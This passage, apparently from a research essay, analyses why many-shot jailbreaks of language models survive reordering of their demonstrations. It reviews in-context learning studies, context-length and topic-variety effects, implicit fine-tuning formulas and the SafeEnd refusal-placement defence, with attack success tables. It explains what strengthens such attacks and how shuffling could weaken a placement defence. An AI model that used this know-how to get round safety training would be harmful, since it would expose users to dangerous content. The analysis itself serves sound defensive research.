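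Because the weights are positive and sum to one, the pull always lies between the weakest and the strongest evidence. If every demonstration pulls toward compliance, no order can turn the overall pull toward refusal. But safety training already biases the model toward refusal, so the pull presumably has to exceed some threshold before the model complies. If the threshold is 0.8, the nearly equal prompt succeeds in all 24 orders, while the prompt with one strong demonstration fails in the six orders that put that demonstration first. If the threshold is 1.0, even the nearly equal prompt succeeds in some orders and fails in others.

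### Recognising a task and learning a mapping

Demonstrations can be consistent in one respect but not in another. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) distinguishes two abilities a model can use when given a prompt. In task recognition, the model identifies a familiar task from the inputs and labels, without needing to know which label goes with which input. In task learning, it learns a new input-label mapping from the pairs.

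Task recognition would explain why models can still classify film reviews well when the demonstrations have wrong labels. Models need task learning to use invented labels such as "foo" and "bar". *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) links the two abilities to different attention heads.

Recognition should depend less on order. Suppose four demonstrations pair names with sports, and one of them pairs Tim with basketball. All four are evidence that the answer should be a sport, as in the table's row of equal values. Only one is evidence about Tim's particular sport, which is more like the row with one dominant value.

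In *Task Schema and Binding*, Kim (2025) tested this distinction with prompts of this type, mainly by copying an internal signal from one run of a model into another. The signal was taken from late MLPs, the parts of a layer that process each token separately. When the signal came from a prompt pairing names with foods, a model reading names paired with sports shifted towards foods in every trial. Averaged over eight models, a signal from the same category preserved the whole effect of the demonstrations, while one from a different category preserved about 1%.

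Particular pairs were harder to transfer. When Kim copied a broader signal from a prompt in which Tim plays basketball into one in which Tim plays tennis, the model answered "basketball" in 62% of cases. But this test was stricter, because the exact word had to become the most likely answer, while any shift towards foods counted as a success in the food test. The gap between 100% and 62% therefore overstates the difference between the two abilities.

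### Recognition over all 24 orders

Kim also put four name-and-sport demonstrations into all 24 orders and ran a copying test on Llama-2-7B. The probability of an answer of the right kind averaged 98.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, and ranged from 90.7% in the worst order to 99.4% in the best. Any word on a fixed list for the category counted as the right kind, so the model could name the wrong sport without lowering this score.

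These percentages make the order effect look smaller than it is. In log-odds against all other answers combined, 90.7% is a margin of 2.3 nats and 99.4% is a margin of 5.1 nats. The best and worst orders differ by 2.8 nats, enough to reverse many answers in a task where the model was less sure. Recognition was steady here partly because even the worst order left the model far from the point where its answer would change, and the same could be true of a successful jailbreak.

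There is no matching test of particular pairs over all 24 orders, but a smaller model, OPT-1.3B, got 11 answers wrong in 24 tests. In eight of those errors, it gave the answer from another demonstration, so it produced the right kind of answer but matched it to the wrong input. Kim attributes these eight errors to recency bias, but the category includes copying from any wrong demonstration, not only the last one.

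Kim reports that order mattered more on tasks the model knew little about beforehand, with a correlation of −0.494 and a p-value of 0.033. This result is hard to interpret because the analysis covers eight types of task, and with eight data points such a correlation would have a p-value of about 0.2.

Llama-2-7B assigned the correct answer a much lower probability when the demonstrations disagreed. With four ordinary demonstrations, the probability was 84.7%. Replacing one with a denial, such as a statement that Tim does not play basketball, lowered it to 23.4%, and replacing two lowered it to 6.7%. Part of the drop may come from having fewer ordinary demonstrations.

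### Why complying resembles recognition

A chat model can write both refusals and helpful answers before it sees any demonstrations, so the prompt only has to make one of them more likely. The demonstrations don't contain the answer to the target query, so the model has no particular pair to copy. But it can infer from them what kind of conversation it is in, and each demonstration indicates the same kind.

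That makes complying closer to naming some sport than to remembering Tim's sport. But safety training specifically discourages answering harmful requests, whereas nothing in training would have discouraged Llama-2-7B from naming sports. A jailbreak therefore has to overcome an opposing preference, which could leave it closer to the threshold than Kim's prompts were. The work covered here includes no experiment like Kim's 24 orders for compliance, so the resemblance remains an analogy.

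### Shuffled steps in coding and science tasks

In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) found something similar in ordinary tasks. They gave Qwen-3.5-9B a prompt with ten past attempts at a task, each with its score, and asked it to try again. The tasks came from MBPP+, a collection of short programming problems, and ScienceWorld, a text game in which an agent carries out school science experiments.

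One version of the prompt kept the beginning and end of each attempt but shuffled the middle, which consisted of lines of code in MBPP+ and actions with their results in ScienceWorld. The table gives average scores, where higher is better. The MBPP+ score is the share of tests passed.

| Past attempts in the prompt | Programming | Science game |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.245 | −42.2 |
| Shuffled inside each attempt | 0.243 | −38.6 |
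| Taken from a different task | 0.122 | −43.0 |
| Random actions or code | 0.102 | −68.2 |

Shuffling made no clear difference on either task. The gap of 3.6 points in the science game is smaller than the standard deviation of 6.1 across repeated runs with shuffled attempts.

The programming result is more useful than the science game result. Using attempts from a different problem halved the score, so the original attempts contained information that helped with that specific problem, and they still helped after being shuffled. In the science game, attempts from a different task did about as well as the originals, so there may have been little task-specific benefit for shuffling to remove.

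This is only partly comparable to a shuffled jailbreak, because Kwon and colleagues rearranged the contents of each attempt, not the order of the attempts. The result supports the idea that a model can use the general form of its demonstrations without following their details, but it doesn't show that the order of whole demonstrations is unimportant.

A separate experiment on programming problems did move whole attempts. The model reproduced the best past program in 3.0% of its outputs when the attempts were in their usual order, and in 13.2% when that program came last. Moving the worst program to the end raised how often the model reproduced it only from 2.5% to 3.2%. Position can therefore affect which demonstration a model copies, even when all the demonstrations are attempts at the same problem.

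### Other explanations that predict the same result

At least two other explanations could account for a jailbreak surviving a shuffle. A long context might weaken refusal whatever it contains, even without a repeated message. Or the jailbreak might depend on covering a variety of topics, which a shuffle leaves unchanged. To tell the explanations apart, an experimenter has to change something other than the order. The table shows what each explanation would predict if it alone were correct.

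| Change to the prompt | Repetition | Context length | Variety of topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the demonstrations | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Replace them with neutral text of equal length | Refusal returns | Little change | Refusal returns |
| Replace some with refusals of equal length | Order matters again | Little change | No clear prediction |
| Replace them all with copies of one | Little change | Little change | The jailbreak weakens |

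Several of these explanations could be true at once. For example, a long context could make refusal less reliable, and the demonstrations could then determine what the model does instead.

### Is it only the length of the context?

Kim and colleagues name context length as the main factor in many-shot attacks, but their prompts also encouraged compliance in other ways. Experiments that separate length from content mostly suggest that length is not the main factor.

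Ackerman and Panickssery gave Llama-3.1-8B long prompts full of harmful requests, paired with either harmful answers or refusals. On two sets of requests, the judges found 54% to 71% of the model's answers appropriate after harmful demonstrations, and 99% to 100% after refusals. A long context full of harmful requests was therefore not enough by itself to stop the model from refusing.

The comparison has three weaknesses. Refusals tend to be shorter than harmful answers, so the prompts probably differed in length. Refusals also push the model towards refusing, which could hide a real effect of length. And all the prompts had to fit into about 8,000 tokens, so the result doesn't rule out an effect in much longer ones.

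Dai and Patel provide a better test because they held the number of demonstrations fixed, at values from 4 to 128, and varied the share that contained harmful requests. The assistant helped in every demonstration. For Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma 4 31B, compliance with a new harmful request generally rose with the harmful share, and at every number of demonstrations the differences were too large to be chance. GPT-OSS-20B mostly refused throughout.

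They then kept the number of harmful demonstrations fixed and added harmless ones, which makes the prompt longer. To summarise the results, they fitted

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln(N_h+1) + \beta_2 \ln(N_b+1)$$

where p is the probability of compliance, $N_h$ is the number of harmful demonstrations and $N_b$ is the number of harmless ones. If length alone weakened refusal, $\beta_2$ should be positive. It was −0.18 for Llama and −0.20 for Gemma, so adding 31 harmless demonstrations would cut the odds of compliance roughly in half. For OLMo it was close to zero, and for GPT-OSS it was slightly positive, at 0.03.

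The harmless demonstrations came first in these prompts, so they did not separate the harmful ones from the target query. For Llama and Gemma, the longer prompt was less effective. Prompt length does not easily explain this result. Nor does the idea that the models respond only to the assistant being helpful, because then the harmless demonstrations would also have increased compliance.

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents harmful tasks and added up to 200,000 tokens of random text, which shows no assistant behaviour. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the abstract, though the results section describes only a halving. GPT-5 kept refusing most tasks. Length can evidently change refusal rates, but it doesn't lower them in every model.

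A lower refusal rate also doesn't always mean a model complies. Grok's score on harmless tasks fell to zero at 200,000 tokens, so Grok may have been failing at everything. The padding came after the harmful task, whereas a many-shot jailbreak puts the long context before the target query. Hadeliya and colleagues found that padding before the task hurt performance less.

The lengths also differ greatly. If the 128 demonstrations in the longest *PANDAS* prompts were as long as Ackerman and Panickssery's, they would take up a little over 20,000 tokens, a tenth of the longest padding.

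Mixed prompts are the clearest evidence that length isn't the whole explanation, because repetition predicts that order will matter again once the demonstrations carry different messages, and length does not. Rearranging Dai and Patel's half-harmful prompts changed compliance considerably in most of the models they tested, although the prompts stayed the same length. Likewise, in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, the effect of adding one refusal to a jailbreak depended strongly on the refusal's position.

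### Does variety matter?

Anil and colleagues found that the variety of topics in the demonstrations affected the attack, while Kim and colleagues found that it had little influence. The disagreement matters because the strict version of the repetition argument assumes that demonstrations are interchangeable, and they aren't if each one adds something different.

Variety does help in some ordinary tasks. *The Role of Diversity in In-Context Learning for Large Language Models* (2025) compared demonstrations chosen only for their similarity to the query with demonstrations also chosen to differ from each other. The more varied sets did better on harder tasks, including reading comprehension. The suggested reason is that very similar demonstrations contain much of the same information. These tests used at most ten or so demonstrations, and the model had to find a correct answer, which a jailbreak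 doesn't require.

A jailbreak can depend on the variety of its demonstrations without depending on their order. If its strength depended only on how many topics the demonstrations covered, every order would give the same result, since shuffling doesn't change the number of topics. Shuffling therefore tests only whether the order of the demonstrations matters, not whether one could replace another.

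Order would matter again if the demonstrations covered varied topics and some topics supplied much more evidence than others for a given target query, as in the bottom row of the first table. Prompts with many topics should then be more sensitive to order than prompts with one. An experimenter could test this by measuring the log-likelihood of a refusal or a harmful answer under each order.

### Repetition doesn't explain why numbers matter

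The weights in the simplified model sum to one, so unanimous demonstrations with evidence of 1.0 each give a pull of 1.0 whether there are four or four hundred of them. Real jailbreaks, however, generally get stronger with more demonstrations.

The model can allow for this if the total weight grows with the number of demonstrations. Multiplying every weight by ten multiplies both the pull and its standard deviation by ten. With evidence of 1.0, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.0, the standard deviation stays at about 2% of the pull, so order remains unimportant unless the prompt is close to the threshold. Agreement among the demonstrations can then explain why order has little effect, but explaining why the attack grows stronger requires some process by which the demonstrations' effects accumulate.

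## Accumulated shift as an explanation, and where position still matters

Longer jailbreaks generally work better, so some effect must build up as demonstrations are added. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, a defence paper from May 2026, suggests that each harmful demonstration moves the model's internal representation of the target query a little further in the same direction. If these shifts simply add up, the order of the demonstrations should make no difference.

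To look for the shift, the researchers put 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful demonstrations before a fixed harmful query and recorded the representation of the prompt's last token. They projected it onto a two-dimensional map made with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. They fitted the map to harmful and harmless prompts without demonstrations, and the two kinds of prompt lay in different regions.

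With one demonstration, the query lay among the harmful prompts in both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and the models refused it. It moved towards the harmless prompts each time demonstrations were added, and with 16 it lay entirely on the harmless side.

The harmful content may not be the only cause. A prompt with 16 demonstrations is also much longer than the single prompts used to make the map, and the paper doesn't report a comparison with 16 harmless demonstrations.

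A query's place on the map also doesn't determine how the model will answer. Qwen's representations had all crossed to the harmless side at 16 demonstrations, but the attack still failed on most requests in longer prompts. The paper reports two different success rates for 32 demonstrations: 39.5% in its main comparison and 22.0% in its test of longer prompts, where the rate reaches 39.5% only at 256 demonstrations.

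### Reading a prompt as a kind of fine-tuning

In ordinary fine-tuning, a program measures the model's error on some training examples, called the loss. It then computes the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the weights would increase the loss fastest, and moves the weights a small step the opposite way. The paper proposes that reading harmful demonstrations has much the same effect on the model's internal state as fine-tuning on them, even though no weights change. This is called implicit fine-tuning. The proposed shift in the query's representation is

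$$\Delta Z(x) \approx -\frac{\eta}{N}\left(J_x g_1 + J_x g_2 + \dots + J_x g_N\right)$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the representation of the target query x, N is the number of demonstrations, $\eta$ is the step size, and $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss on demonstration i. The matrix $J_x$ converts a small change in the weights into the resulting change in $Z(x)$. Each term in the sum is the effect that a small training step on one demonstration would have on $Z(x)$. The formula is first-order, so it leaves out effects proportional to the square or higher powers of the step size.

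A sum is the same in any order, so this account predicts that jailbreaks survive shuffling. In the model that multiplies each demonstration's evidence by a position weight, this means every demonstration has the same weight.

But the formula predicts that order is irrelevant whatever the demonstrations contain, even in a four-shot sentiment prompt, where order can matter a great deal. The survival of shuffled jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence for the formula, which can't explain why the two kinds of prompt differ.

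*COLD-Steer* (Sharma and Trivedi, 2026) uses the same formula to estimate how one real gradient step, averaged over a few examples, would move a model's representations. It then adds that shift directly while the model runs, which changes the model's behaviour without training. The approximation is sound for a real gradient step if the step is small. Applying it to a jailbreak also requires assuming that reading a prompt acts like such a step.

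Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, use order as evidence against that assumption. If in-context learning were equivalent to a training algorithm, reordering the examples would affect both in the same way. But reordering changes the results of in-context learning and not those of gradient descent on the average loss.

Some training methods process examples one after another, so their results can depend on order. Shen and colleagues therefore also tested two common variants of gradient descent, SGD and Adam. They gave LLaMA-7B eight news-classification demonstrations in ten orders, and its output probabilities varied considerably more under in-context learning than after training with either method. The jailbreak paper cites this work in support of implicit fine-tuning, but Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence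 between in-context learning and gradient descent is still an open hypothesis.

Other researchers have shown that a transformer could in principle train a smaller model inside itself while reading a prompt. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) reports no known sign that real models do this.

### The problem with dividing by N

The formula also does not easily account for the growth it is meant to explain. Suppose every demonstration pushes the query in the same direction, and a full step on any one of them would move it by 0.1. The shifts from 16 demonstrations sum to 1.6, but dividing by 16 brings the total back to 0.1. Under this formula, a jailbreak with 16 demonstrations should move the query no further than a jailbreak with one, unless the step size grows with N.

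Removing the division solves that problem, and the paper's equation for real harmful fine-tuning does not include it. The shift would then be 0.1 with one demonstration and 1.6 with sixteen. But a first-order formula is reliable only for small shifts, and hundreds of small shifts in the same direction may add up to a large one.

Shen and colleagues object to the same factor in an earlier theory of in-context learning. A trained model has fixed weights, but the theory requires one of its weight matrices to change with the number of demonstrations and to become infinite when there are none.

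### Two steps in either order

The paper has a second formula, which works through the prompt one token at a time. It comes from Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, who study an attention layer followed by an MLP. They prove that removing the context leaves the output unchanged if the MLP's weights change in a particular way. The changed weights can take the form

$$W_n = W_0\,(I + h_1A_1)(I + h_2A_2)\cdots(I + h_nA_n)$$

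$W_0$ is the original weight matrix, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves any matrix it multiplies unchanged. $A_i$ represents the effect of token $i$, and $h_i$ is a step size.

A product of matrices, unlike a sum, can depend on the order of its factors. Each $A_i$ also depends on the tokens that come after it. The step-by-step formula therefore doesn't guarantee that order is irrelevant, and the paper's two formulas make different predictions.

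The product is an exact rewriting of the block's computation, so it leaves the final output's dependence on order unchanged and doesn't prove that order matters, either. Dherin and colleagues show that the changes reduce to a plain sum in a simplified form of attention.

They also point out that any series of additive weight changes can be written as gradient steps on a suitably chosen loss, so the resemblance to training partly follows from algebra. Their experiments provide better evidence, since the implied weight changes pointed in much the same direction as those from real fine-tuning. But the experiments used small transformers trained on linear regression, which is very different from refusal in a chat model.

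A simple example shows when the order of training steps matters. Let s stand for the model's tendency to comply, starting at 0. Each demonstration moves s a tenth of the way towards a target t, which is +1 for compliance and −1 for refusal:

$$s_{\text{new}} = s + 0.1\,(t - s)$$

If the +1 comes first, s rises to 0.1 and then falls by 0.11 to −0.01. If the −1 comes first, s ends at +0.01, a difference of 0.02. If both targets are +1, s goes to 0.1 and then to 0.19 in either order.

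For any two targets, the gap between the orders is the square of the step size (0.1²) times the difference between the targets. A first-order formula omits terms of this kind. With targets of 1.0 and 0.9, the gap is only 0.001.

These small gaps can add up. With eight demonstrations of each kind, s ends at +0.32 if all the compliant ones come last and at −0.32 if they come first. With sixteen compliant demonstrations, s ends at +0.81 whatever their order.

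| Compliant demonstrations | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final value of s | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

So a sequential process can produce a shift that accumulates with each demonstration and still survives shuffling, if the demonstrations all push the model in the same direction. Real demonstrations would push it in slightly different directions, so some order effect should remain.

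### Distance from the threshold

As with sentiment labels, a shuffle could change a jailbreak's margin substantially without changing the answer. If a harmful answer leads a refusal by 3 nats, it still leads after a shuffle that reduces the margin by 1 nat. The same reduction would put the refusal ahead if the lead were only 0.5 nats.

Gao and Gao found changes of more than 1 nat in half of their shuffled classification prompts. The work covered here includes no comparable figure for jailbreaks. Suppose, though, that shuffling changes the margin by a normally distributed amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 nat. A prompt with a margin of 3 nats would then fail after about 0.1% of shuffles, and one with a margin of 0.5 nats would fail after 31%.

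The *PANDAS* shuffle test used prompts chosen because they had succeeded. These prompts could therefore have survived shuffling mainly because many of them were far above the threshold. But a prompt can also succeed by a narrow margin, so this explanation depends on how much margins vary between prompts compared with how much they vary between orders of the same prompt.

Suppose that each prompt has an average margin over all its orders. Across prompts, these averages follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ nats, so about half of the prompts succeed. Changing the order again moves the margin by a typical 1 nat. The correlation between a prompt's margins in two random orders, and the chance that a successful prompt still succeeds after a shuffle, are then

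$$\rho = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + 0.5} \qquad\qquad P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

| Standard deviation between prompts (nats) | Successful prompts that survive a shuffle |
|---|---|
| 1 | 73% |
| 3 | 90% |
| 10 | 97% |

By symmetry, the same share of failed prompts still fail. Even if a shuffle typically moved the margin by 1 nat, most successful prompts could easily keep working and most failed ones keep failing. *PANDAS* reports roughly this pattern, which could occur even if jailbreaks were as sensitive to order as ordinary prompts.

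There is evidence for such a threshold from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 demonstrations in which an assistant answered yes-or-no questions in line with some persona, such as a narcissist. Then they measured the probability that the model would answer a new question the same way. The log-odds fitted the formula

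$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where b is the model's starting preference, $\gamma$ measures how strongly the demonstrations count, and $\alpha$ makes each extra demonstration count for less. With b = −4, $\gamma$ = 1 and $\alpha$ = 0.5, for instance, the model would become more likely than not to follow the persona after 16 demonstrations. The margin would be 1 nat at 25 and 4 nats at 64, so a loss of 1 nat would matter at 25 but hardly at 64.

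Bigelow and colleagues also pushed the model towards or away from the persona by adding a fixed vector to its internal representation. Near the crossover, a small push could change the model's behaviour sharply. After many demonstrations, the model followed the persona almost every time, regardless of the push. A version of the formula that included the pushes predicted held-out results with an average correlation of 0.98.

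A shuffle may act like one of these pushes, but the experiment didn't test that. The formula contains only the number of demonstrations, and the researchers fitted it to averages over many prompts, where order effects in opposite directions would cancel. Yes-or-no persona questions are also much simpler than requests for a full harmful response.

Recording the margin before and after each shuffle would help show whether a jailbreak survives because its demonstrations all agree or only because it is far from the threshold. If agreement protects it, a shuffle should barely move the margin. If only distance protects it, the margin should move as much as in ordinary prompts, and jailbreaks that barely succeed should often fail after a shuffle.

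### One refusal at the end of a long jailbreak

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* describes a defence called SafeEnd, which adds one demonstration of a refusal after the target query. The same demonstration is used for every attack. The researchers also tried placing it at the start of the prompt and in the middle of the harmful demonstrations. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B with 32 harmful demonstrations, on the two collections of harmful requests that *PANDAS* also used.

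| Position of the refusal example | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal example | 63.5% | 74.8% |
| Start | 58.0% | 69.0% |
| Middle | 42.5% | 51.2% |
| After the target query | 4.2% | 4.5% |

This result contradicts the paper's first-order account, which adds the refusal's shift to the shift from the harmful demonstrations. Under that account, the refusal would have the same effect in any position, but it removed 5.5 points on HarmBench when placed at the start and 59.3 when placed after the query.

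The researchers also compared SafeEnd with In-Context Defense, which uses several refusal examples. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, introduced this method and put one or two examples before the user's message. When the message is itself a many-shot jailbreak, that places the refusals ahead of all the harmful demonstrations. The comparison used ten examples, and the paper says only that they were inserted into the prompt. These are the success rates of many-shot jailbreaks on HarmBench:

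| Model | No defence | Ten refusal examples | SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 55.0% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% | 34.0% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 9.7% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 9.8% | 4.2% |

One example placed after the query did far better than ten placed elsewhere. But the two defences also use different examples, so the experiment on position is better evidence that placement matters.

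Refusal examples can work well against other attacks. In *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (2025), four safety examples reduced average attack success to below 10% across three families of open models. The attacks simulated jailbreaks found in real use, and the system could retrieve examples that suited each attack. A few refusals may have less influence when dozens of demonstrations show compliance.

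SafeEnd had little effect on ordinary use. Across seven benchmarks and the four models in the table, no score fell by more than 0.7 points. Llama's rate of wrongly refusing harmless requests rose from 9.0% to 9.2% in one test and from 8.0% to 8.4% in another. Qwen's rate doubled on the second test, but only from 1.6% to 3.2%.

### Why did the last position work so well?

The paper's explanation is that refusals have an unusually concentrated effect, so one can outweigh many harmful demonstrations. This idea comes from *Safety at One Shot* by Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), who actually fine-tuned their models. Training on 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate of a Llama 3 model from 1.5% to 95.5%, and further training on one refusal reduced it to zero. They found that the gradient from safety examples lies mostly in a few directions, nearly opposite to the harmful gradient.

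SafeEnd uses the same refusal example, but puts it in the prompt once. Zhang and colleagues selected it from 256 candidates and trained on it ten times, after the harmful training had finished. Their result shows that one example can have a large effect on the weights, but it doesn't show that putting the example in a prompt once has a similar effect.

In a model like Llama, the causal mask prevents text after the target query from changing the query's representation. That text can only affect what comes later, including the point where the answer begins. This is another difficulty for the paper, which describes the refusal as moving the query's representation back to where the model would refuse.

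The two-step example suggests how recency could affect s. Suppose there are 32 compliant demonstrations and one refusal, and each moves s a tenth of the way to its target.

| Position of the refusal | Final value of s |
|---|---|
| No refusal | 0.966 |
| Start | 0.962 |
| Middle | 0.932 |
| End | 0.769 |

The ranking matches the experiment. But even with the refusal last, s is about as high as it would be with 14 compliant demonstrations alone. If refusals have no extra strength, a recency effect of this size seems too weak to reduce attack success to 4%, unless most of the prompts were close to the threshold.

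SafeEnd also changes which question comes last, because it puts a question and its refusal after the target query. The model might respond to that newer exchange or continue in the style of the refusal. Either would lower attack success without undoing the effect of the harmful demonstrations.

The remaining success rates give some reason to suspect this. *PANDAS* found that success rates for Llama-3.1-8B without any jailbreak were 26.0% on HarmBench and 0.6% on AdvBench. If SafeEnd only cancelled the effect of the demonstrations, one might expect similar rates with it, but they were 4.2% and 4.5%. The two papers may have used different requests and judges, so the comparison is only suggestive.

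SafeEnd also brought two other attacks, Crescendo and X-Teaming, down to 0.0% on every model and both collections. Both use multi-turn conversations rather than a long series of demonstrations, so an explanation based on cancelling demonstrations doesn't obviously cover them.

Scores on ordinary benchmarks did not collapse, as they should have if models generally ignored any question that came before the refusal. The models evidently still answered harmless questions in that position, so the explanation can't be that they lose the target query completely. But they might treat harmful and harmless queries differently when a refusal follows.

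Putting a harmless question and answer after the target query would help show how much of the effect comes from changing the last question. Putting the refusal immediately before the target query would test recency while keeping that query last. Neither arrangement is among the paper's three positions, and the paper also reports no test that reorders the harmful demonstrations among themselves.

### What reordering could do as a defence

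Shuffling demonstrations that all agree is different from moving one that disagrees. In the example with steps of a tenth, reordering 32 compliant demonstrations changes nothing, but moving a single refusal from the start to the end lowers s from 0.962 to 0.769. A jailbreak can therefore resist random shuffling and still be sensitive to the position of a refusal, so the *PANDAS* test and the SafeEnd results don't conflict, even if part of SafeEnd's effect comes from the changed last question.

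Shuffling the demonstrations in a prompt would probably do little on its own against an ordinary many-shot jailbreak. It could matter more when the demonstrations are mixed, but Dai and Patel found that compliance varies between arrangements, so a random order could make a particular prompt either safer or less safe.

Shuffling could also weaken a defence that relies on placement. If a system added one refusal after 32 harmful demonstrations and then shuffled all 33, the refusal would come last only about 3% of the time. A developer using both methods would need to shuffle first and then add the refusal. Reordering also disrupts ordinary conversations, because later messages often refer to earlier ones.
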